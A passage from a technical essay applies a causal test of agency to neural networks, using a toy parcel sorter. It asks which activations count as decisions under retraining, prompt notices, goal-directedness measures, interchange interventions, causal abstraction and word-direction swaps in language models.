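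They judge agency itself by a different criterion, the origin of a system's objective. They say that deep learning systems, including language models, lack agency because designers specify their objectives from outside, while a bacterium that maintains its own metabolism has a minimal form of it. By that criterion, the parcel sorter contains no agent, whichever variables are chosen. Kenton and colleagues' test depends only on whether a mechanism changes when the consequences change, regardless of where the objective came from.

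## What could change an activation's mechanism once the network is trained?

A deployed network usually keeps the same weights from one input to the next, and the weights determine how each activation depends on the input. If nothing can change the weights, Algorithm 1 finds no arrows into the mechanisms inside the network, and Algorithm 2 labels every activation and the output as chance nodes. Before running the experiment on a trained network, we therefore have to decide what can adapt.

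Kenton and colleagues run into the same difficulty with simpler machines. A thermostat turns on the heater when the room is cold. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on, so by their definition it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat a policy learned by reinforcement learning (training by reward) the same way. The learned policy by itself is frozen and generally not an agent, but the system that includes the training process is one, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they see it as an insight that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the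 process that created them.

A co-author applied the same reasoning to Ryan Carey's example of a spinal reflex. The reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution. He contrasted these cases with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt without evolving again. Humans are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them what has changed. A language model has frozen weights, like the learned policy, but it can respond to a description of a change, as humans can.

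An experimenter could therefore retrain the whole network in the changed world, retrain one part and freeze the rest, or leave the weights unchanged and describe the change in the prompt. The labels below for each procedure are unpublished and come from applying Kenton and colleagues' definitions to cases their paper does not discuss.

### Retraining the whole network

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For a weight w that feeds an activation h, the change depends on a product of two factors:

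∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) × (∂h/∂w)

If the belts in the parcel sorter swap roles, the same command leads to a different loss. The first factor changes for almost any activation that affects the loss, so the weights that produce that activation follow a different path in training. If the experimenter cuts h off from everything it feeds, the first factor is zero, those weights receive no signal, and the activation's mechanism no longer responds to the swap. The edge from Ũ to the activation's mechanism is therefore terminal, and the activation is a decision.

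This argument relies only on h affecting the loss, so it applies both to a unit near the input that detects the edges of a box and to a unit near the output that carries the command. The exceptions are units that receive no training signal on any input and units for which the change happens to make no difference. Nearly every unit therefore counts as a decision, and the test can't be used to locate decisions within the network.

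The changes seen after retraining reveal little, as a network with two weights shows. Let s be +1 for a fragile parcel and −1 for a sturdy one, let h = w₁s and a = w₂h, and let the loss be ½(w₁w₂ − t)², where t is 1 under the original belt roles and −1 after the exchange. Suppose training gives w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = 0.91, whose product is about 1. After the exchange, the product must become −1, so exactly one weight must change sign. Gradient descent in small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so the larger weight can never pass through zero. Therefore w₂ ends at −0.91, while w₁ falls to 0.62 and then returns to 1.1. If the two starting values had been swapped, w₁ would have changed sign instead.

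Algorithm 1 needs only one setting in which a mechanism responds, so h and a are both decisions if the starting weights count among the settings. Which of them ends up inverted depends only on which weight happened to be larger. Retraining from random weights doesn't distinguish units within a layer either. In an ordinary fully connected network, these units are interchangeable at the start, so they have the same distribution of learned rules over many random starts, and the test must give them all the same label.

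### Retraining one part

Retraining one part with the rest frozen is closer to what Algorithm 1 prescribes than full retraining is. As in the earlier table for the parcel sorter, whichever part can adapt is labelled a decision. But here both experiments use the same trained network and differ only in which weights the experimenter has unlocked. If we test each part in turn and combine the results, both H and A are labelled decisions, as they were under full retraining.

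The procedure can also change the activation it is supposed to classify. In the original sorter, H is 1 for fragile parcels, which go to belt 1, so we could read H either as a description of the parcel or as a command. The belts then exchange roles. If we freeze the readout and retrain the first part, H becomes 1 for sturdy parcels, which now belong on belt 1, so H is now a command. If we retrain the readout instead, H is still 1 for fragile parcels, so it is a description. The result depends on which part we retrain, so it doesn't show which of the two H was in the original trained network.

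Retraining a single part does show how well that part can perform with the information it receives. Suppose a frozen first part identifies the parcel correctly only 60% of the time. At p = 0.9, the best readout then puts a parcel on a suitable belt with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, compared with 0.9 for a perfect first part. This result reflects how much information reaches the readout, but doesn't show where the original network determined the command.

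### Describing the change in the prompt

Now suppose the sorter is a language model that receives a written description of each parcel and a notice about the conveyor and the belts. The experimenter changes the notice but not the weights, runs many parcels through the model, and records H for each. For each notice n, the rule H = f(S, n) gives H for every parcel. If we call this rule the mechanism H̃, then H̃ can change with the notice even though the weights, and therefore f, stay fixed.

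Without a notice, the model receives the same input whether or not the belts have exchanged roles, so its rules stay the same and it contains no decisions. With a notice, the labels depend on where in the network the notice takes effect. If the layers before H combine it with the parcel description and the readout only passes on the result, H is a decision node and A is a chance node. If H encodes only the kind of parcel and the notice reaches the readout by another route, A is the decision node. An interchange intervention can distinguish these cases by running the model with the old notice but replacing H with its value under the new one. If the command changes as it would under the new notice, the adaptation takes place before H.

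| How the experimenter runs the test | H | A |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the whole network | decision | decision |
| Retrain the part before H only | decision | chance |
| Retrain the readout only | chance | decision |
| Fixed weights, no notice | chance | chance |
| Fixed weights, notice takes effect before H | decision | chance |
| Fixed weights, notice takes effect in the readout | chance | decision |

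Only in the last two rows does the difference between the labels come from the way the trained network works.

This procedure treats the model as a policy oracle, a function that gives the policy π_σ that a system would follow under each intervention σ on its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses such an oracle to prove that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. For almost all decision problems of the type it covers, the optimal policies under a large set of interventions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of the utility. If the policies fall slightly short of optimal, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall.

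The proof works by finding the interventions at which the best policy switches. In a small example not taken from the paper, a system guesses whether the next parcel is fragile and earns 1 if it is right. Parcels are fragile with an unknown probability q, which is above 0.5. The experimenter announces a probability m of replacing the next parcel with a sturdy one. The chance of a fragile parcel is then (1 − m)q, and the best guess switches to "sturdy" when this falls below 0.5. If the system switches at m = 0.375, the experimenter can infer from its behaviour alone that q = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

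This argument does not depend on how the system arrived at each policy. Richens and Everitt include the idealised case of an agent that knows which change has occurred, and a prompt can supply that knowledge. We can make the same kind of list of answers for an activation by recording the rule for H, instead of the rule for the command, under each notice. The idea of an oracle also applies to the parcel sorter, but their theorems do not cover it, because they apply to tasks such as prediction, in which the decision does not influence the environment, and they exclude changes to the utility. The sorter's command moves the parcel, and exchanging the belts' roles changes the utility.

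Some evidence suggests that a network with fixed weights can adapt in this way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids described in text. They compared its performance on each grid before and after reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures, so the model's moves followed the goal to its new place. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and several planned moves. Activations recorded before the model's written reasoning contained more information about the map and longer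 plans, while those recorded afterwards contained more about the next move. So some of the model's activations seem to represent its surroundings, and others what it is about to do.

### Telling a representation of the world from a choice

Both kinds of activation change when the experimenter rewrites the prompt, so a response to a notice is not enough to identify a decision. In principle, the second condition for a terminal edge can separate them, because it requires a decision's response to disappear once the decision no longer has any effect. The test proposed below uses that condition, and nobody appears to have run it.

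Let E be an activation that represents which belt suits the parcel, and let C be an activation that represents the command the model is about to give. The experimenter varies two notices. One concerns the belts' roles, which are either normal or exchanged. The other concerns the conveyor, which either follows commands, reverses them, or is disconnected, so that every parcel goes to belt 1 whatever the model does. A model whose commands have no effect gives a default command of 0. For a fragile parcel, the activations would be:

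| Belts | Conveyor | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | follows commands | 1 | 1 |
| exchanged | follows commands | 0 | 0 |
| normal | reverses commands | 1 | 0 |
| exchanged | reverses commands | 0 | 1 |
| normal | disconnected | 1 | 0 |
| exchanged | disconnected | 0 | 0 |

While the conveyor works, both E and C respond when the belts swap roles. When it is disconnected, C no longer responds, but E still does because the parcel still has a suitable belt. The edge from the belts' roles is therefore terminal for C but not for E, so only C is a decision.

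Results from real models may be less clear. A model might keep naming the suitable belt out of habit after the experimenter has disconnected the conveyor, which would make C look like a representation of the world. Arghal and colleagues saw something similar in a variant of their grids where a key normally opens a door on the way to the goal. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another variant, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected it in 67.3% of runs. Read literally, Algorithm 1 would treat a response that persists after the key loses its effects as a sign that the model values the key for its own sake, but it is at least as plausible that a familiar object distracted the model. Measuring how much a response shrinks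 would therefore be more informative than checking only whether it vanishes.

The opposite error, mistaking E for a choice, is also possible. When a model's commands have no effect, working out which belt suits the parcel is unnecessary, so E might stop responding. Ending the prompt with a question about the suitable belt would keep E in use, but E would then have an effect again, through the answer.

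### A cut that the model cannot know about

In the table, the experimenter disconnects the conveyor, which is outside the network. Strictly, the test for a terminal edge requires cutting the activation off from its own children, and the agent must know about the cut. Inside a network, the experimenter can easily stop an activation from affecting later layers by overwriting the value passed to them. But the earlier layers have already computed the activation, and with fixed weights they will compute it the same way next time. The activation would keep responding to the notices as before, so every activation would fail the test.

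Writing in the prompt that a connection has been cut is not enough either, because ordinary training may not have linked a phrase such as "unit 512 in layer 20" to what happens in that unit. Retraining the network with the cut in place lets it adapt, but brings back the problem that almost every unit becomes a decision.

A notice about the conveyor is a fair substitute for cutting the connection inside the network when the activation affects the outcome only through the command. In both cases, the choice makes no difference to the outcome. The substitute fails if the activation has another effect, such as on a written explanation that the warehouse staff will read. It also can't distinguish between successive activations that carry the same choice. If layer 20 computes the choice and layer 21 copies it, both stop responding when the conveyor is disconnected, so both count as decisions.

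A related problem appears when E and C are in the same graph. Algorithm 1 then has to hold E's rule fixed while it tests C's. Suppose the belts swap roles while the experimenter keeps E at its old values. C's best response would be to invert E, but in the trained network C keeps copying it, because the later layers receive no signal that E is out of date. C's rule therefore does not respond to the belts. Its response to the conveyor is not terminal, for the same reason that the mouse's response to the ice was not. E's rule responds to the belts even when commands have no effect. Algorithm 2 therefore finds no decision in the graph with both activations, although it finds one in the graph with only C. Kenton and colleagues' proof rules this out by assuming that every decision-maker responds optimally to changes in the others' rules, which the parts of a frozen network cannot do.

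### Is the notice a mechanism or an input?

Under the prompt procedure, the notice is part of H's mechanism. But the notice is text in the prompt, like the description of the parcel, so a modeller could equally treat it as a second ordinary input. H's rule would then be the fixed function f of both inputs, so it would not adapt, and H would be a chance node.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make this objection to the whole method in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse observes whether the cheese is on the left or the right and moves towards or away from it. They point out that one can express the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the version that includes them. They conclude that what makes a variable a mechanism is "left undefined".

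The co-author replied to Carey that repeated rounds separate lasting mechanisms from variables that change each round. This works for a notice that stays at the top of the prompt while the system sorts a thousand parcels. But another participant in the forum discussion objected that an agent that can reflect and plan can switch its policy after a single event, so object-level variables can influence mechanisms within a round. The language-model sorter does this when it applies a new notice to the next parcel. For such a system, whether a change is a mechanism intervention doesn't depend on how long it lasts. The modeller has to say which inputs count as facts about how the world works and hold those fixed while the others vary.

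The adaptation also takes place in activations. As the model processes the notice, it computes activations, such as M, that carry the notice's content forward to the point where it handles the parcel. If the graph leaves out M, H's rule changes with the notice, and H can be a decision. Adding M as a parent of H makes H a chance node, because the weights fix H's rule given M and the parcel. M can't be a decision either, because the weights also fix how it depends on the notice. A graph that includes everything the network computes therefore contains no decisions.

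This result is less damaging than it looks, because a similar argument would apply to the mouse. The mouse stores what it has learned about the ice in its brain. If a graph included the relevant brain states as ordinary variables, the only mechanisms left would be the laws of biology, which don't adapt to ice. The test can detect an agent only if the modeller counts the agent's memory as part of its decision rule. For a language model with fixed weights, that memory consists of activations computed from the prompt. It seems reasonable to treat them the same way, but the modeller then has to separate the activations that store the rule from those that result from it before running the test.

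### Measuring goal-directedness without adaptation

MacDermott and colleagues avoid these problems with a measure that needs neither mechanism variables nor adaptation, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how well one can predict a variable's behaviour by supposing that it is a decision aimed at a given utility. To calculate it:

1. Pick a variable D as the supposed decision and a utility function U.
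2. For every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. These policies model agents of every degree of competence.
3. Take the one that best predicts what D actually does, and find the average logarithm of the probability it gives to D's choices.
4. Subtract the same average for a model that picks every option with equal probability.

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. The average for a coin flip is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score, and a variable that cannot affect the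 utility always scores 0.

By this measure, a frozen policy can be highly goal-directed without its training process, and so can the thermostat. The thermostat's score would stay high even if someone rewired the heater, because a policy that reliably does the worst possible thing scores as highly as one that does the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such policies a negative score instead.

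MEG can rank the parcel sorter's variables, which Algorithm 2 cannot do. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Suppose H always equals S and a random sampler flips H to the opposite command one time in five, so that A equals S 80% of the time. H then scores 0.69 and A scores 0.19, which is a reason to put the decision at H. The input S scores 0 because the network handles fragile and sturdy parcels equally well, so changing the kind of parcel gains nothing. But an early activation that only recorded the kind of parcel would also score 0.69, because the result depends on it in the same way. MEG also cannot distinguish E from C, because if we score each conveyor setting separately, both score 0.69 whenever commands have an effect and 0 when they do not.

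Unlike Kenton and colleagues' method, MEG never requires the system to adapt, but the experimenter must be able to run different policies in the environment. MEG describes the system only in situations where someone has observed it, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying the measure under interventions might fix this, but they leave that to future work.

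The score also depends on which goal is assumed. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal region at the edge of a grid while avoiding a cliff. As the region grew from one square to four, the best policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because doing well on an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model against the text it outputs. The same problem affects activations, because the paper's theorem on intermediate goals implies that replacing a distant target with variables that carry all of the activation's influence on it can never lower the score. H scores at least as highly when the target is the command and the parcel as when it is the final result, but a higher score there is weaker evidence of what the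 network is for.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues from problems of this kind that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that measures of it show only how well a formal model fits a system. It argues that behavioural measures depend on the formal account of goals they assume, and that probes depend on the meaning assigned to internal states. MacDermott and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They follow Dennett in thinking that a goal is worth ascribing when it helps to predict behaviour, and they describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides.

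No study found so far has applied MEG to internal variables. MacDermott and colleagues hope to do so with utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input, which would put the supposed goal inside the network but leave the decision at the output. Arghal and colleagues cite MEG but use probes for their internal analysis. Treating an activation as the decision would require a different experiment, in which the researcher overwrites H with each possible value for each kind of parcel and records how often the parcel lands on a suitable belt. The parcel sorter has four such combinations, and its weights can stay the same. In a large network, a single layer's activations can take too many values to try them all, so the researcher would first have to decide which differences between them matter.

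## Which parts of a network can serve as the candidate variable?

The algorithms of Kenton and colleagues take a list of variables as given, but their paper gives some advice on how to choose them. A variable should stand for something the modeller cares about, either because an agent could use it to influence other things or because it matters in itself. The modeller should know exactly how to measure and set both the variable and its mechanism. The variable's values should be exhaustive, so that one always applies, and mutually exclusive, so that no two apply at once. Variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another.

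Measuring and setting a variable is easy in a neural network, because a researcher can read and overwrite any number the network computes. The other requirements are harder to meet. Activations vary continuously, so a researcher who wants H to have only two values, "belt 0" and "belt 1", has to sort activations into two classes. If the classes leave a gap, an intervention can push the activation into it, where H has no value. Variables must also be logically independent, so a graph can't contain both the full state of a layer and one of that layer's neurons, because the state fixes the neuron's value.

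### Units of different sizes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys the units that researchers have singled out in such networks. Large units are hard to interpret. Smaller units are more specific, but there are far more of them.

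| Unit | How to measure it | How to set it | What can bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state at one layer and token position | Record the whole vector | Overwrite it with the vector from another input | Later attention heads that read other positions |
| Neuron | Record one number | Overwrite it with zero, its average, or its value on another input | Other neurons and the residual stream |
| Attention head | Record the vector it adds to the residual stream | Replace that vector | Other heads and the residual stream |
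| Direction or subspace | Project the state onto it | Change that component and leave the rest | All other directions, and other positions |
| Learned sparse feature | Run the state through a trained encoder | Add or remove the feature's direction | Other features, and whatever the encoder misses |
| Subnetwork | Record the activations it passes on | Replace those activations, or change its weights | Any connection outside it |

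A full state carries so much information that replacing it often has side effects, and knowing that the state contains a choice doesn't show how the network encodes it. In a standard transformer, the later layers compute everything from the states at all positions of one layer, so no information can bypass that layer. This is true of every layer, including the first, so it doesn't show where the network computes the decision.

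Some neurons have a clear role. In a network that generates images, David Bau and colleagues found neurons responsible for trees or windows and confirmed this by switching them off and on. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Groups of neurons might make better candidate variables, but a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, which is too many to search.

When researchers disable one attention head, others sometimes compensate, which can hide the first head's influence. Algorithm 1 avoids this problem only if the compensating heads are in the graph, where it can hold them fixed.

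A direction is a weighted combination of neuron activations, such as 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which makes directions easier to label than neurons. But there are infinitely many directions, and the weights that define one are not part of the network, so researchers have to learn them with an outside tool, such as a probe.

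A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Mueller and colleagues class it as a correlational method, so a researcher still has to intervene on a feature to find out what it causes. If the dictionary contains more features than the activation has dimensions, the features can't all be set independently, and a graph that included them all would break the rule that variables must be logically independent.

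A subnetwork belongs with the mechanism H̃, so it can't serve as H. H is the activation that the subnetwork passes on.

### Swapping activations between two runs

An interchange intervention tests what a unit controls by giving it the value that it takes on another input. The following example, which does not come from a published study, applies it to a version of the parcel sorter with two neurons. S is again 1 for a fragile parcel and 0 for a sturdy one, and N is 1 if a notice says that the belts have exchanged roles and 0 otherwise. The network computes

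h₁ = max(0, S − N), h₂ = max(0, N − S)

and sends the parcel to belt 1 if h₁ + h₂ is at least 0.5.

| Parcel | Belts | h₁ | h₂ | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fragile | normal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| fragile | exchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sturdy | normal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sturdy | exchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher thinks that the network first works out the suitable belt, C, and then copies C into the command. To test whether h₁ is C, the researcher would:

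1. Run the network on a base input, such as a fragile parcel with exchanged belts. The command is 0.
2. Run it on a source input, such as a sturdy parcel with exchanged belts, and record h₁, which is 0.
3. Run the base input again with h₁ set to the recorded value. The command is still 0.
4. Make the matching change in the simple model by setting C to its value on the source input, which is 1. The model predicts a command of 1.
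5. Compare the two commands. Here they differ.

Four base inputs and four source inputs make 16 pairs. The network and the simple model agree on 11 of them, so h₁ has an interchange intervention accuracy of 69%, and by symmetry so does h₂. Replacing both neurons together gives agreement on all 16 pairs, but this result means little, because an interchange is informative only if it leaves something from the base input in place. Replacing both inputs, S and N, would also give agreement on all 16.

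Replacing only the sum h₁ + h₂, while keeping the difference h₁ − h₂ from the base input, also gives 16 out of 16. This is better evidence for C, because the rest of the state stays the same. But giving a sum of 0 to a sturdy parcel with exchanged belts requires h₁ = −0.5 and h₂ = 0.5. These neurons never produce negative values, so part of the evidence comes from states that the network never reaches without intervention.

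A different simple model passes just as well. In it, h₁ means "fragile and normal", h₂ means "sturdy and exchanged", and the readout sends the parcel to belt 1 if either is true. Replacing h₁, h₂, or both with values from different inputs always gives the command this model predicts. The first model represents the choice of belt with a single internal variable, while the second has no such variable before the readout. Both describe the network correctly, but they can't be combined in one graph, because the values of h₁ and h₂ fix their sum.

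### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and co-authors turned such comparisons into a general account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. They built on Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's definition of when one causal model is an abstraction of another. In their account, a map relates the network's states to the states of a simpler causal model. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the network if, under that map, interventions on the model have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network.

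In the strictest version, each variable of the simple model has its own group of neurons, and the groups do not overlap. Since networks often spread a concept over many neurons, Geiger and co-authors allow the researcher to transform a layer's activations first. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this transformation the alignment map, φ. It has to be invertible, so that the researcher can apply it, exchange some of the new coordinates, and transform the result back:

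h′ = φ⁻¹(exchange(φ(h)))

In the two-neuron sorter, φ turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂), and the interchange affects only the first coordinate. In larger networks, researchers usually find φ by distributed alignment search. They decide in advance how many coordinates each variable of the simple model gets, then adjust φ by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after interchanges match the simple model's predictions. They measure success by the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs. In practice, they use only values that the network computes on some input, and they restrict φ to linear maps, which assumes that the network encodes each variable along straight directions.

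### What happens without the restriction to linear maps

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be linear, and some variables may need a curved map. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week on a circle. But Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

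1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different states.
3. In every layer, at least one state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the variables of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a state identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the value that any variable of any algorithm would have on that input. If some state also leads to each output, the map can write a state that produces whatever output the algorithm prescribes, and so can carry out the algorithm's computation itself.

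Sutter and colleagues regard these two assumptions as the strongest. They show that the second assumption almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists but not that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, a three-layer network received four short vectors and had to judge whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With linear maps, the variables for the two equalities were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as Geiger and co-authors had also reported. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers vanished and accuracy was close to perfect throughout, so the linear result may not show where the network computes the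 equalities. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even when the network had random weights. For a third algorithm, which copied the first vector, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small for that case.

A second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, which had to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. The simple algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes, even though only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task when trained. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn the task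 at around step 3,000. Linear maps approached that accuracy only once training was complete.

These maps worked on new test sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test on unseen data would not have exposed them. Their accuracy was low when the sentences contained names absent from the maps' training data, which suggests that the maps had learned facts about particular names instead of finding a variable in the network. Testing with new names therefore seems to be a practical safeguard. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how complex a map may be, and they recommend linear maps only where there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly.

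### Many alignments in a small network

Restricting φ does not make the alignment unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check almost every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. (The parcel sorter's suitable belt is the XOR of S and N.)

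They first looked for circuits, meaning subnetworks that give the right answers when the rest of the network is removed. They found 85, with an average of 535.8 consistent ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started instead from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that could hold the algorithms' internal variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

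As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only the sparser circuits.

Not all of these explanations differ in important ways. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm, which might happen when one layer copies a value from another. But some of the explanations involve different algorithms, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one.

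It is unclear how far the result extends to large language models. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, and the number fell significantly up to four gates, so a demanding mixture of tasks may leave fewer explanations to choose from. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

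An earlier dispute bears on how much this matters. Makelov and colleagues argued that replacing part of an activation can activate a dormant pathway, one the network does not normally use, and so give a misleading picture of how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found by distributed alignment search can still be used to predict and control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues think the two sides had different goals and that making this explicit resolves the dispute.

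Someone who wants to change the sorter's commands only needs H to predict and control them. Treating H as a decision node also requires evidence that the network normally chooses the belt there, because an intervention could produce the right command through a pathway that the network never uses for ordinary parcels.

High interchange accuracy supports a claim about where a decision is located only if further checks also pass. The same kind of map should fail on a network with random weights, and the original map should keep working on inputs unlike those used to find it. The researcher should also test alternative locations and algorithms. If several pass, the evidence shows that the network can be modelled with a decision at H, but not that the decision is located only at H.

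Kenton and colleagues' test compares H's rule before and after a change in the world, so it also requires H to have the same definition in both cases. If the researcher trains a new φ after the belts exchange roles, H's rule may appear to change only because the definition of H has changed. A reasonable precaution would be to find φ using one set of notices and keep it fixed for all the others, though nobody appears to have tried this.

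### Directions tied to words

A candidate that avoids some of these problems comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced to general readers in July 2026. The researchers studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the state would change the final state at the same and later positions, then averaged over positions and 1,000 varied prompts:

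J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The Jacobian lens combines J_ℓ with the model's last step, which turns the final state into a score for each token. This gives one direction per token. Adding more of a token's direction makes the model, on average, more likely to produce that token now or later.

To exchange one concept for another, they measured how much of each concept's direction the activation contained and swapped the two amounts:

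h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

V holds the two directions, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps those amounts. Everything outside the two directions stays the same.

For one prompt, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping that direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

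In another experiment, closer to a decision, the model saw a series of its past choices between A and B, ending in A. The prompt said that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat or switch. Directions for words such as "repeat" were active after the happy outcome, and directions for words such as "switch" after the sad one. Swapping them between the two prompts flipped the choice both ways, so these directions influence which letter the model picks. But the researchers did not change what the choices led to or stop the choices from affecting the outcome, so the experiment cannot show whether the model sets these directions for the sake of an outcome, as a decision node requires.

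Sutter and colleagues' objection applies less to this method than to a trained alignment map, because the directions are linear and come from general text, so they can't have been fitted to the algorithm under test.

The token directions do not describe an activation uniquely, because there are more tokens than dimensions. For instance, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in two dimensions, the activation (1, 1) could contain one unit of each of the first two or one unit of the third. The researchers therefore allow only a small number of directions at a time, typically no more than 25, and describe the exact limit as somewhat arbitrary. The directions also overlap, so setting one can change the reading of another, which violates logical independence. They do not correspond to a single place in the network either, since the swaps covered many token positions and often a band of layers.

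The researchers also tested whether the intermediate concept could affect the answer without passing through the word directions. On 90 questions with an unspoken step, they found a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word-direction part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant word directions at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its influence on these questions had passed through the word directions.

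In other tasks, the direction for "Spanish" was active but did not always affect the output. When the model was given a passage in Spanish and asked to name a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered García Márquez, but it answered Victor Hugo when that direction was swapped for the one for "French". When asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish with or without the swap. A graph with H at that direction would therefore suit the question about the author, but not the choice of language for continuing the passage.

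## Is a choice that can be read from activations already a decision?

When an activation predicts what a network is about to do, researchers sometimes say that the network has already decided. The word "decided" could mean any of three things here, and each needs its own test:

1. Readability: a probe can read the choice from the activation.
2. Control: changing the activation changes the choice.
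3. Adaptation: the activation's rule changes when the consequences of the choice change, and stops responding when the choice has no consequences.

Being able to read a choice from an activation is the weakest evidence that the activation is a decision, because a good enough probe could predict the parcel sorter's command from the camera image alone. A probe on an activation therefore needs a baseline, such as a second probe that sees only the input. If the two probes do equally well, the activation may contain only facts about the input.

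The control test rules out activations that merely accompany the choice. But the metal strip in a thermostat passes this test, since bending the strip by hand turns the heater on. The strip fails only the adaptation test, which is the one test of the three that corresponds to a decision in Kenton and colleagues' method.

### Tool calls that a probe can predict before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models, which are language models that write out a chain of thought before they respond, choose whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. They tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. One was When2Call, a benchmark of situations in which a model should call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that it can't help. The other combined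 two parts of the BFCL benchmark, one with simple solvable requests and one with requests that the available tools don't match.

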